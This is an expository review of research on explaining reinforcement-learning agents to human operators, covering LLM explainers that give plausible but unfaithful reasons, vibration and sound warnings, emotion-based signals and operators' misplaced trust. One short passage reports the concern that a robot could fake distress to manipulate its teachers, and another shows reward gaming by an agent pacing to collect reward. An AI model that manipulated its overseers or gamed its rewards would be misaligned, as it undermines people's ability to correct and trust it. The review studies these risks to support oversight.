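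In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested how often three language models get the underlying facts wrong in seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a reservoir and a job-scheduling task. They asked questions on which an explanation might depend, such as which action is best or whether the goal is still reachable. They graded the answers with a model checker, a program that can calculate the exact chance of success from every state of such an environment.

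On test cases chosen to be difficult, the three models scored 85%, 70% and 43%, while random answers scored 51%. Despite its high average, the best model identified a best action in only 25% of cases in the scheduling task, slightly less than random guessing. All three were open-weight models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But an operator of a scheduling system would still need a test on that system rather than an average over puzzles.

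*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) gave two language models everything they needed to explain a robot's decisions, including the structure of its control program, but they often missed the true cause, especially when cause and effect were separated in time. An earlier study, *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024), sorted language models' mistakes into types, including faulty logic, misread history, bad physics and bad arithmetic, any of which can appear in a grammatical sentence.

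### Plausible without being faithful

A faithful explanation changes when, and only when, the internal quantity it reports changes. A language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't meet this condition, because the task description often contains enough detail to write one. If the prompt mentions a parcel, a corridor and a stack of crates, the model can explain a setback without using δ.

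This happened when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain ambiguous moves by their rescue team, such as the engineer's. An expert judged 20 explanations for each type of team. Without information about how the agents usually behaved, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 70% of cases for the teams that cleared rubble at once and in none for the teams that explored first. It seems to have given the more natural explanation for a rescue every time. With the path from the decision tree, it named the right strategy in 90% of cases for both types. Even then, it identified the exploring team's immediate goal in only 35% of these cases. Zhang and colleagues also observed that laypeople struggle to recognize invented facts, so a designer can't count on operators to catch them.

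A sentence can also read fluently when the number behind it is wrong. In the supplement to *TalkToAgent*, the researchers mention correcting an error in the tool that calculates how much each reading influences an action. The correction changed the results slightly and left the main conclusions intact. But the explainer described the faulty results as smoothly as the corrected ones, so a reader could not have detected the error from its tone.

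*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains a language model to explain an agent's decisions but leaves the decision out of the prompt, so that the model can't simply restate it. The model must instead base its explanation on the situation that led to the decision. This makes the explanation more informative, but it doesn't establish that the agent used the same reasons.

### Change the signal and read the sentence again

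The definition of a faithful explanation suggests a direct test. An engineer saves everything that the explainer received at one moment, changes only the signal and generates the sentence again. For the delivery robot, the test could look like this:

| What the engineer changes | What a faithful sentence does | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with ten repetitions | Makes the same claims each time | The cause varies from one repetition to the next |
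| δ from −5.5 to +5.5 | Turns from bad news to good | It still reports a setback |
| δ from −5.5 to −0.5 | Stops calling the change large | It still reports a sharp drop |
| The crates in the explainer's copy of the image, with δ still −5.5 | Still reports the drop | It reports that all is well |

The repetitions come first because language models can word the same answer differently each time, as *TalkToAgent* acknowledges. The engineer should compare the claims in the answers and ignore differences in wording.

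The numbers also have to remain consistent. If the explainer receives the robot's predictions along with δ, changing δ to +5.5 requires changing the new prediction from 5 to about 17.2. Otherwise the explainer gets contradictory inputs, and its response proves little.

A template that prints δ will show a change from −5.5 to −4.5, but one that prints only "large" or "normal" will not. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance the smallest change the sentence should show.

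Claims about causes need a different test, in which the engineer produces the same δ and the same image twice, once with real crates and once with a smeared lens. An explainer that gives crates as the cause both times is wrong in the second case, so without further information it should recommend a check instead of naming a cause.

A sentence can pass all these tests and still give the wrong reason for an action, because it may accurately report a number that the agent didn't use to choose it. The delivery robot picks the action with the highest Q-value, so "it turned left because left had the higher value" is true by design. The water-tank agent instead chooses actions with a network that it trains using Q-values. Its Q-values therefore help explain how it learned a habit, but they don't select its next action.

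The gap can be wider in agents built from language models. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) found that they could read the relative values of possible actions from a model's internal activity, even when the model preferred a worse action. To claim that a value caused an action, an engineer has to change the value inside the agent and see whether the action changes. Changing only the explainer's copy of the value tests the sentence but not the agent. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) similarly argues that when a model explains its own output, the explanation is just another run of the model, with no built-in connection to what produced the first answer.

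### "Likely" or "70%"?

Many operators will want to know how sure the system is, and a designer has to choose between a word and a number. People disagree widely about what the words mean. In the essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Colleagues who had approved the wording had understood it to mean odds ranging from 20–80 to 80–20.

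Readers can misinterpret probability words even when their definitions are published. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested sentences from the panel's reports on readers in 24 countries (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, 2014). Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations moved closer to the definitions when the numerical range appeared next to the word. These readers were members of the public reading about the climate. Operators who see the same alarm every day may learn what its words mean, but adding the number takes almost no effort.

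A percentage alone doesn't show how much data it is based on. "70%" could mean that 7 of 10 similar trips went well or that 700 of 1,000 did. With 10 trips, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, while with 1,000 it would be between about 67% and 73%. The operator also needs to know what the percentage counts. "A 70% chance of a blockage" might refer to this trip, to today or to all alarms of this type.

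A sentence based on counts deals with both problems: "The corridor was blocked in 7 of the last 10 cases like this one." The operator can see what the evidence is and how little of it there is. This works only if someone has checked those cases and recorded the results. A δ of −5.5 isn't a probability and can't be converted into one without such a record. Until the record exists, calling a blockage "likely" is as much a guess as printing "70%", and it would be better for the display to report the drop and prompt someone to look.

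## Can sound, touch or the language of feeling carry the signal instead?

Even a good sentence takes a second or two to read, and the operator may be looking elsewhere. If someone were steering a robotic arm towards a wall, the arm would hit it before they finished reading the warning. Some researchers have therefore used sound or touch instead of words to convey a prediction as the agent makes it. Others present prediction errors as familiar feelings, such as joy, fear or sudden insight.

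### A vibration before the collision

The best evidence for vibration comes from *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019). Five able-bodied people used a joystick to swing a robotic arm from side to side in a box 27 cm wide. They had to get close to each wall without hitting it hard. They wore blindfolds and listened to music so they couldn't see or hear the arm.

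A general value function predicted the electrical load on the shoulder motor, which rises when the arm pushes against something. With a discount of 0.92 and 20 updates a second, the prediction covered about the next 0.6 seconds. When it passed 900, a small motor in a sleeve vibrated against the person's shoulder. Because the prediction is a discounted total, 900 corresponds to a steady load of 72 per step, on a scale that goes up to 1,024. For comparison, the participants also did the task with no vibration, and with a vibration that started when the measured load passed 420, by which time the arm was already touching the wall.

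The predictive vibration reduced the average load compared with both no vibration (p = 0.031) and vibration on contact (p = 0.038). Vibration on contact did not reduce the load significantly compared with no vibration. The paper describes a single order for the tasks, with the predictive vibration last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice should also have reduced the load between the first two conditions, where it did not fall significantly, but five people are too few to rule out a practice effect.

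*Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2014) had already reported an advantage over vibration on contact in a preliminary version of the work. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) adds that the user in that version did not know which kind of vibration the arm was giving, so the user's expectations are less likely to have produced the result.

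The vibration had one meaning and called for one response, which was to stop pushing. Parker and colleagues also suggest that mobile phones have taught people to treat a vibration as a prompt to act.

The researchers stopped the learning after a practice session in which participants deliberately pushed the arm against the walls. If the learning had continued, successful warnings would have weakened later ones. The function predicts the load that results from how the user actually moves, and a user who always stops in time causes very little. The prediction would fall, the vibration would stop, and the user would hit the wall again. The lower prediction could be accurate, but the user needs to know what will happen if the arm *keeps going*. Parker and colleagues propose *off-policy* learning, in which the agent learns about one way of behaving while the user behaves in another.

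### A vibration before the arm acts by itself

Edwards and colleagues used vibration to signal that a robotic arm was about to make one of its automatic switches between joints. A motor on the user's forearm vibrated faster as the prediction behind the switch rose, and a light came on when the arm switched.

One able-bodied person did a three-minute task four times with each of four control methods. Without the vibration, this person was often unsure whether the arm was about to switch, and made more mistakes. In the trial the paper shows in detail, the arm switched by itself once without the vibration and 12 times with it. The vibration significantly reduced the number of manual switches, but the total switching time was about the same as with a simpler system that only reordered the list of joints.

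The vibration probably also affected what the arm learned, because whenever users undo a switch, they weaken the prediction behind it. Hiding a prediction from the user can therefore keep it from becoming strong enough to act on.

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* cites this experiment as evidence that hidden predictions cause distrust, but the experiment involved a single person and measured switching rather than trust.

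A harder task gave mixed results. In the master's thesis *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (Edwards, 2016), three able-bodied people used the arm to move five balls over a divider, ten times in a row. Each round took at least 75 manual switches with a fixed list of joints and at least 35 with a list that reordered itself. When the arm could also switch by itself, always with the vibration, the first participant needed fewer than 35 manual switches in several rounds. The second saved no manual switches and made more switches overall. The third, who was the experimenter, often needed fewer than five manual switches.

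The first two participants reported unexpected switches, for example when they paused near a ball to adjust the arm's position. The vibration signaled the timing of a switch but not which joint would become active. Edwards observed that people often waited for a switch they expected, which used up some of the time the switch should have saved. If a wrong switch came just as the user started moving again, the system counted the movement as approval and learned the mistake.

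Edwards suggests putting lights in the joints, which would give users a better signal of which one is next. Edwards also suggests adding a short delay after each switch during which movement doesn't count as approval, so the agent would be less likely to misread its user.

### Sound cues and learned risk-taking

Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues tried using sound to carry the signal in *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (2019). The only participant, one of the researchers, stood on a virtual platform with six fruits that changed colour as they ripened. Picking a fruit gained or lost points, depending on how ripe it was. At regular intervals, night fell for about 20 seconds, and the participant could not see the colours, but a software assistant still could.

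The participant trained the assistant by touching fruit with the left hand, which taught it how many points each colour was worth. One version of the assistant played a fruit's own sound whenever it predicted a gain. Another learned when to play the sound from the points the participant then won or lost.

With either assistant, the participant picked more fruit at night but also made more mistakes. The version that learned when to play its sounds looked promising in a recalculated score, but that score left out every loss, including losses from acting on a misleading sound. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* later described the sounds in this experiment as helping people forage better, which is more than the original paper shows.

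*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) studied an agent that was still learning while someone relied on it. The participant, again a member of the research team, stood in a warm spot to fill a heat gauge, which took about 27 seconds, and could exchange a full gauge for a point. An icy wind blew roughly every 20 seconds and emptied the gauge if it caught the participant for a fifth of a second. The agent predicted the wind and vibrated a hand-held controller when its prediction passed a threshold.

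The researchers compared an agent that divided time into coarse steps near the wind's arrival with one that used finer steps. The fine agent learned more slowly but eventually became more accurate. Both started every five-minute trial with nothing learned. When the wind came at fixed intervals, the coarse agent gave a usable warning after the second gust, while the fine one needed six or seven gusts, which took about two minutes.

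Over ten sessions, neither agent significantly increased the number of points. At fixed intervals, the participant spent less time in the wind with either agent than with none. At random intervals, only the coarse agent helped. The participant usually waited for the coarse agent's vibration before moving, but often moved before the fine agent's vibration and sometimes used it only to check a mental count. This person seems to have valued an agent that was useful early over one that became more accurate later. An engineer who tunes a warning only for its final accuracy could therefore lose the operator's trust before the warning becomes accurate.

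Trust also led the participant to gamble, sometimes feeling the warning but staying because the gauge was almost full. The participant scored 14 points between a warning and the wind, 13 of them with the coarse agent. Brenneis and colleagues note that this agent gave more notice than necessary, so there was simply more time to gamble. Either way, people can learn how much margin a warning leaves and start to use it up.

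### Joy, distress, hope and fear

People have to learn what a vibration means, but emotional expressions might need less explanation because people already interpret one another's. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), Broekens argues that all emotions are manifestations of the temporal-difference error, δ. In this theory, joy is a current positive δ and distress a current negative one. Hope and fear involve anticipating positive or negative errors, so an agent can have them only if its model of its surroundings can represent uncertainty.

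The theory fits some familiar facts about feelings. An expected present brings less joy than an unexpected one, just as δ shrinks when a reward becomes predictable. But the same property makes the words risky on an operator's display:

| Feeling | Signal | How it could mislead someone watching the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Positive δ | A robot that delivers exactly as predicted shows none |
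| Distress | Negative δ | It halves over eight trips while the crates are still in the way |
| Hope | Anticipated positive δ | If half of all trips end early by luck, hope comes with an equal amount of fear |
| Fear | Anticipated negative δ | A collision that the robot fully expects causes no error, so the robot shows none |

The last row is the most worrying. In this theory, certain harm produces no fear, though people would expect a robot's fear to be greatest when harm is certain.

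The earlier *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) matched hope and fear to the value of the current state instead. The robot facing the crates has a value of 5, so it would be both distressed and hopeful. A fully expected collision would lower the value, so this definition could show fear where the later one does not. A designer who puts "fear" on a screen would have to tell operators which definition applies, which removes much of the advantage of using an everyday word.

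Even if δ explains human emotion, people may not be able to read it in a robot's expression. Hilpert and colleagues, who include Broekens, cite earlier studies in which signals of this kind had psychologically plausible intensities and produced believable behaviour. But an observer can find a robot's distress believable without being able to tell whether δ is −5.5 or −0.5. Hilpert and colleagues write that using such signals to explain a robot to its teacher remains largely unexplored.

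### Insight: an "Aha!" signal

Their own proposal, called Insight, is meant to correct a specific mistake: people often assume that a robot which keeps failing isn't learning. Insight is supposed to show that the robot has just learned something, even if its behaviour hasn't changed yet. It is the average size of the last N prediction errors, ignoring their signs:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

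Hilpert and colleagues used N = 5. They ignored the sign of each error because a pleasant surprise and a disappointment can lead to equally large updates, and they averaged the sizes of the errors so that the signal would last long enough for someone to notice. If the delivery robot makes one error of −5.5 and four errors of zero, Insight is 5.5 / 5 = 1.1.

They set five criteria for a signal of this kind:

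- **Relevance:** it addresses a misunderstanding that researchers have actually observed.
- **Interpretability:** it corresponds to something people understand intuitively.
- **Faithfulness:** it reflects a relevant part of the learning process.
- **Scalability:** it works over short and long timescales.
- **Generalizability:** it uses standard parts of reinforcement learning, so it can work with many kinds of agent.

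They then tested Insight in a simulation of a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot earned 0.5 for cleaning each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. It used a discount factor of 0.95 and a step size of 0.1, and at first it explored on 10% of its moves. The researchers ran it for 300 episodes, each an attempt at the whole task, with each of five random seeds.

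Early on, Insight rose after every reward or penalty. Once the robot had found a reliable route, it kept to that route but was still learning, and the highest readings moved backwards from the exit towards the start, episode by episode. Temporal-difference learning produces this pattern because the cell before the exit gains value first, then the cell before that one.

Insight's highest peaks came in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's reward visibly rose. The reward levelled off at about step 2,500, while Insight continued in shrinking waves. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that teachers could use Insight to decide when to help. When it is low, more teaching is of little use if the robot behaves well, but the robot needs help if it behaves badly.

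In the delivery robot's blocked corridor, Insight would be useful because it would reveal learning that doesn't show in the robot's behaviour. If all the robot's other errors are zero, Insight peaks at 1.1 on the first trip and at about 0.5 on the eighth. But it would also be weakest just before the robot changed its route, so a person waiting for a big "Aha!" might give up too soon.

No teacher or other observer has yet seen the signal in a test. Hilpert and colleagues say that future experiments must establish whether teachers understand it and whether it changes how they teach. The simulation provides evidence of faithfulness, and an existing collection of people's comments about learning robots supports relevance. But for interpretability, they only assume that people will understand an "Aha!" signal as intended. The simulation also provides little evidence of scalability or generalizability,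 because it used one grid and one learning algorithm. They chose the five-step window by hand for that grid.

### Is a large error really an insight?

The robot's errors shrank as it learned because the grid's rewards were fixed, but they would not shrink if the rewards were random. In the two streams of errors used earlier to explain unexpected demon error, insight stays at 5 for the stream that alternates between +5 and −5, where there is nothing to learn, but is only about 2 for the stream that averages −2, where the world has changed. Unexpected demon error is higher for the second stream.

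This could lead to a bad decision. For example, if a loose camera cable keeps causing large errors in both directions, an operator who takes a high Insight reading as a sign of learning will leave the robot alone when the cable needs fixing.

A large error can also make the agent worse, as when the delivery robot lowered its correct value for the junction. Insight would have risen just as much as for a real discovery, because it measures only how far recent outcomes differed from predictions. Expressing it as "Aha!" adds the claim that the agent now understands something better.

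One possible remedy is to compare readings over time. If Insight in the same corridor falls from one trip to the next, the predictions there are probably improving, but a reading that stays at 5 suggests noise. The agent would need a window longer than five steps and a record for each place.

### The vases and "trauma"

Average readings were highest when the robot stepped on a vase, and they stayed high late in training. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma" pattern. They say the word should not be taken literally, but they also say the pattern suggests the robot "remembers" these encounters as more traumatic than good ones.

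A simpler explanation is that the robot rarely steps on a vase once it has learned to avoid them. With a step size of 0.1, each visit removes only a tenth of the remaining error. If the prediction starts at 0 and nothing else of value follows, it develops like this:

| Earlier visits | Predicted result of stepping on the vase | Error on the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
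| 5 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| 20 | −0.88 | −0.12 |

Learning is slower still in the grid because the robot may have to learn up to 16 separate predictions about one vase. It can enter the vase's cell from up to four sides, with any combination of the two dirt patches already clean.

The exit's reward is as large as the vase's penalty, but the robot reaches the exit again and again, so the error there has many chances to shrink. A reward of 1 that the robot rarely found would also keep producing large errors, and nobody would call that a trauma. Hilpert and colleagues give the same explanation for their result, which is that the signal at the vases can't decay because the robot avoids them.

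A large error means that the robot's prediction is still too mild, because it hasn't yet learned the full penalty. The word "trauma" is therefore misleading, since it suggests that the robot has an especially strong memory of the vase. The robot avoids the vase even with this mild prediction, because −0.10 is enough to make another route look better.

Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a trauma reading could explain why a robot avoids an empty corner, perhaps because an obstacle used to be there. This could work with a map of past readings, like the ones in the paper, but not with the live signal, because a robot that avoids the corner makes no new errors there. An accurate label on the map would be "large errors on few visits", with the number of visits and the sign of the errors beside it.

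### The risk of over-trust

Hilpert and colleagues warn that simulated emotions may lead people to think a robot is more capable or sentient than it is. They also warn that a robot could use such signals to manipulate its teachers, for example by imitating distress to get more feedback. They add that people from different cultures or neurodiverse groups may interpret an "Aha!" signal differently.

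Their main protection against over-trust is faithfulness, in that Insight comes from actual prediction errors. This rules out an invented display of feeling, but someone can still misread a real one. Even if Insight tracks the size of recent errors perfectly, the person watching may take it as evidence of understanding.

A study could measure this by showing people two robots that fail equally often, one that is learning to avoid a blocked corridor and one with a loose camera cable. One group would see the signal as "Aha!", another would see it as "large prediction errors", and a third would see no signal. If the "Aha!" group was the most likely to leave the faulty robot alone, the metaphor would be harmful.

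## What do people misread when they do not know how the agent works?

Without a signal such as Insight, people can judge a learning robot only by its behaviour. To find out how people interpret that behaviour, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, began by interviewing nine people, five of them students who had met reinforcement learning before. Each watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The agent had no map or plan. It used *tabular Q-learning*, which means that it stored one Q-value for each action in each state and adjusted one of them after every move.

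The interviews yielded 264 statements. Nearly half were about the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions or how it learned. Of these four themes, decisions came up most often (50 statements) and learning least often (18).

A larger study followed, with 34 people and two simulated robots. One robot used the same method to clean a room without breaking vases. The other used neural networks to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants watched videos of each robot at early, middle and late stages of learning and answered a question on each theme after every video, giving 816 responses. The researchers built the questionnaire around the themes, so the answers show what people imagine when asked, but not whether they would think in these terms unprompted.

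| Theme | What one observer said | What the agent had |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | "safely place it across the table for the patient" | Rewards for bringing the box closer to the target and for delivering it |
| Knowledge | "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto, because he memorized it" | A Q-value for each move from each tile |
| Decisions | "Calculating the right path where the dirt is" | A comparison of the Q-values for the next move |
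| Learning | "it split the room into four quadrants" | A small correction to one Q-value after each move |

People invented goals for the robots even though the researchers had told them what each robot was rewarded for. Some of these guesses were nearly right. Several participants thought the robots wanted to be quick or efficient, and a discount does make an agent favour short routes. Guesses about safety are more likely to be wrong. One interviewee thought the agent on the lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward did not include safety.

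The delivery robot loses points for collisions, but it will still risk one if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose its present route is worth 10 points, all from the parcel, and a short cut that saves one step would raise this to 11.1. If the short cut carries a 20% chance of hitting someone, the expected penalty is at most 1 point, so the robot takes the short cut (assuming that a collision wouldn't slow it down). An operator who thinks the robot wants to be safe will not be watching for this kind of risk.

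### Visible progress and hidden learning

People were good at judging progress. Hilpert and colleagues asked participants how much each robot was improving, and the ratings rose steadily. Early on, participants thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, but later they thought the other one was, and the robots' rewards showed the same reversal. By the final videos, participants had almost stopped remarking on a robot's lack of knowledge.

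This is encouraging, but the videos made the task easy. They compressed 10,000 attempts at cleaning the room into 94 seconds, whereas someone in a corridor sees one attempt at a time. The researchers also measured real progress by reward, which is roughly what an observer sees as success. By that measure, the delivery robot makes no progress on its eight blocked trips, although it learns on every one.

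In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues reexamined the same answers for mistakes that could mislead a teacher. Some people mistook exploration for randomness or a complete failure to learn ("It didn't learn anything"). Others overlooked gradual improvement or thought the robot had its priorities wrong. The paper quotes examples but gives no counts, so it's unclear how common these mistakes were.

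Exploration could cause the first mistake. If the delivery robot made a random move 10% of the time, a 20-step trip would include two random moves on average, and 88% of trips would include at least one. The robot could therefore do something odd on most trips even if it had learned the route perfectly.

People can also mistake an agent's narrow learning for forgetting. One participant thought the robot had clearly learned something, then lost that knowledge when it made another error. But when a tabular Q-learner breaks a vase by stepping right, it lowers only the Q-value of stepping right from that tile. Its Q-value for approaching the same vase from above doesn't change. The robot may therefore break the vase again without having forgotten anything, which will confuse a person who assumes it has a map of the room.

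A few of the quoted "mistakes" are reasonable descriptions. One person wrote, "It's not really making decisions, just kinda doing stuff until something works," which is a fair summary of early trial and error. It becomes a mistake only if the person concludes that the process can't work and steps in to stop it.

People who misunderstand how an agent learns can also teach it badly. Hilpert and colleagues recount experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people used rewards to tell the learner "yes, like that" and kept doing so even when it hindered learning. The agent, however, learns to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose an operator gives the delivery robot 1 point for every step towards an office door, and this is its only reward. When the robot is one step from the door, going in earns 1 point and ends the trip. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, stepping back and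 forth forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7, so the best policy is to pace outside the door, even though the operator meant "keep going".

### Three robots with the same ability

Showing people diagnostics does not necessarily correct their misunderstandings. In *The Who in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) asked two groups to imagine being stranded on another planet, where robots had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch their food. The groups were 96 US undergraduates on an AI course, who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI.

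Everyone watched three robots succeed and fail. All three replayed the same moves, which came from a single trained Q-learning agent, and they differed only in what they displayed:

- one gave reasons in everyday language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders
- one announced its action, for example "I will stand still"
- one showed the Q-values of its five possible actions, with no labels

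In one scene the highest number was 2.07 and the next highest was 1.33. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were, but someone who knew could have worked out that the robot slightly preferred one action, presumably standing still.

They then ranked the robots on five questions. In this table, "level" means that the difference was not statistically significant:

| Question | AI students | People without AI background |
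|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it can do the task | Reasons first; announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
| Willingness to give it another chance | Reasons first; announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
| Understandable | Reasons, announcements, numbers | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
| Intelligent | Reasons, numbers, announcements | No clear order |
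| Friendly | Reasons, announcements, numbers | Reasons, announcements, numbers |

The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they thought the robot with the numbers was more intelligent. In their written comments, some explained that they took the numbers as a sign that the robot had a method. One student couldn't follow the method but "could see that it was using some mathematical calculations", while the robot that announced its actions showed no sign of making decisions. Others, including one who wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things", expected the numbers to help them find faults later, even if the numbers made no sense now.

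Few of the students worked out that each number belonged to an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Even fewer guessed that the numbers measured expected reward, although the students had recently studied it.

People without an AI background were impressed for almost the opposite reason. Some thought the numbers were a higher form of expression because they couldn't understand them. One participant who couldn't make sense of the output wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent". But this group had less confidence in the robot with the numbers than in either of the other two robots.

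Compared with the online workers, the students were significantly more likely to rank the numbers highly for confidence, a second chance and understandability. Their odds of giving a higher rank for understandability were almost nine times as great. The groups did not differ significantly on intelligence, so the students' extra faith in the numbers was mostly a belief that they could use them.

Ehsan and colleagues call this faith unwarranted, because a Q-value shows how strongly an agent prefers an action but not why. That is a little harsh on the students, since labeled Q-values can help people find a fault. In the reward-bar experiment, for example, everyone who noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties had seen the bars. One student in the robot study said only that the numbers would be the most useful output for debugging if their meaning were clear, which is reasonable. But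 the evidence didn't support having more confidence in one robot than another, since all three made the same moves.

The announcements also gave several people without an AI background undeserved confidence. They liked that the robot did what it said, which reassured them that "nothing crazy is going on". But the program produced each announcement from the action itself, so the two would have matched even if the robot had announced that it was moving right and then moved right into the lava.

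The robot that gave reasons is the clearest case of misreading, and it did best overall. A language-translation method that learns from human explanations generated its sentences, giving a plausible account of the action as if a person had taken it. Of the three displays, this one had the weakest connection to the numbers that determined the robot's moves. In Ehsan and colleagues' data, the AI students placed more unearned confidence in fluent reasons than in numbers, although the paper concentrates on misplaced faith in numbers. Some participants also said they liked this robot's personality and wanted it to succeed.

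The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of paid online workers. Participants also only ranked the robots and explained their rankings, without having to decide whether to rely on one.

### Displays for air traffic controllers

Professional operators might be harder to impress, because they know the task and will have to deal with the consequences. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested a decision aid with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 trainees close to qualifying. The aid proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its better candidate solutions. This is not reinforcement learning, but like operators of a reinforcement learning agent, the controllers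 had to judge the recommendations of a program they hadn't built.

The plain display showed only the recommended routes and the instructions to give. The other display added a heat map of routes the program had explored, with green for those that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart and red for those that didn't. A controller could use it to check whether an aircraft might turn left when the program had recommended right. The map was harder to read where green and red overlapped, because an aircraft could pass there only if another one changed course enough.

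The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical activity in the brain. Workload was significantly lower with the heat map, but the display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the scores. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Controllers were also more willing to use the aid when it had the heat map, although they didn't think the heat map made any difference to how well they would work with the aid.

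In the interviews, however, trainees generally preferred the heat map, while experts ended up favouring the plain display, partly because they feared the heat map would hide important information on a crowded screen. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in how the heat map affected the groups, but a study of 21 people could easily have missed one.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that tools like this could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but their published results don't include either, and in the interviews controllers associated the plain display with faster work. A lower workload could mean that the heat map made a recommendation easier to check, or that people who saw it felt less need to check. Some controllers, especially trainees, also began to doubt their own solutions when the program proposed something different, which is good only if the program's solution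 was better.

Workload and trust don't always improve together. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that people working with a reinforcement learning agent, in a NASA simulation that gives one person several tasks at once, trusted the agent more after it was fine-tuned. But their average workload, on a scale up to 100, was also higher with the fine-tuned agent (65.2) than with the original (55.8), which a designer who measured only trust would have missed.

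A single trust rating may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) draws on observation of UK air traffic controllers and interviews with them. It describes their trust as something they keep adjusting to local conditions, using experience they build up and share with colleagues, rather than a yes-or-no verdict on a system. Someone who supervises the delivery robot might similarly trust it in the long corridors, distrust it near the kitchen and change their mind about both after talking to the night shift. An average rating of 3.8 out of 5 would not show where they trust the robot or how that trust changed.

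### Trust can rise while people catch fewer mistakes

None of these studies of numbers and heat maps established whether people made better decisions, and asking people what they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring that. In the driving study that combined reward bars with videos, the combination produced the most correct answers, but more than half of the participants ranked it last.

Even a count of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose the delivery robot asks its operator to approve 100 routes, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. These made-up figures show what could happen when its designers add a fluent explanation to each request:

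| | Good routes approved | Bad routes rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| With explanations | 88 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 89 |

The operator trusts the robot more and makes more correct decisions, but now catches only one bad route instead of six, and catching bad routes is the reason for having an operator. If approving a bad route is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the total harm rises from 58 to 92.

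A useful study would therefore include many cases in which the agent is wrong, and report approvals of good decisions separately from rejections of bad ones. The three robots on the distant planet failed in half of the videos, but participants watched each failure from start to finish and could not prevent it.

### Teaching operators how the agent learns

The obvious remedy is to explain how the agent works. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) proposes using technical concepts from a robot's architecture to correct people's beliefs about it, instead of presenting the robot as a social partner. Hindemith's later thesis, *Development of Transparency Mechanisms to shape Functional Mental Models* (2022), tested ways of doing this with inexperienced users. An instruction video combined with a visualization of what the robot was doing improved their mental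 models most, and people with better mental models interacted with the robot more successfully. The thesis also discusses how treating a robot as human can be a hindrance.

These results concern a robot's control architecture, which a person can learn once. A learning agent is harder to explain because its behaviour changes. An operator of the delivery robot would need to know at least that some of its moves may be random, that it learns from rewards and not from what people mean by them, and that a correction can take many trips to show in its behaviour.

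But an introduction doesn't prevent every misreading. The 34 people who watched the cleaning robot had received a lay introduction to reinforcement learning, and some still denied that the robot was learning. The AI students had taken exams on the subject, and most still failed to recognize a list of Q-values. Neither study compared people with and without the same lesson, so the lessons may still have helped. Hindemith's combination of instruction and live visualization seems more promising than instruction alone, because it connects the general idea to what the robot is doing at that moment.

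### Labels and a second look

The AI students might have done better with labels. For the delivery robot, a labelled display could read: "Predicted reward: left 10, right 7. A delivery is worth 20. Usual range at this junction: 8 to 12." An operator could then see which number belongs to which action, what the units are and whether today's figures are normal.

There is little direct evidence that adding labels works. Ehsan and colleagues didn't test a version with labels. The closest evidence is about words, from the readers of climate reports who understood "likely" better when the numerical range appeared next to it. Labels should at least remove the mystery that impressed some people without an AI background. They might not change the students' feeling that mathematics is a sign of intelligence, and could even strengthen it.

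Researchers could test whether people respond to the content of the numbers by adding a robot that displays the same labelled numbers in shuffled order, so that they no longer match its actions. If people had as much confidence in this robot as in the one with correct numbers, they would be responding only to the presence of numbers. This result is plausible, since explanations with no real justification also increased trust in earlier work that Ehsan and colleagues cite.

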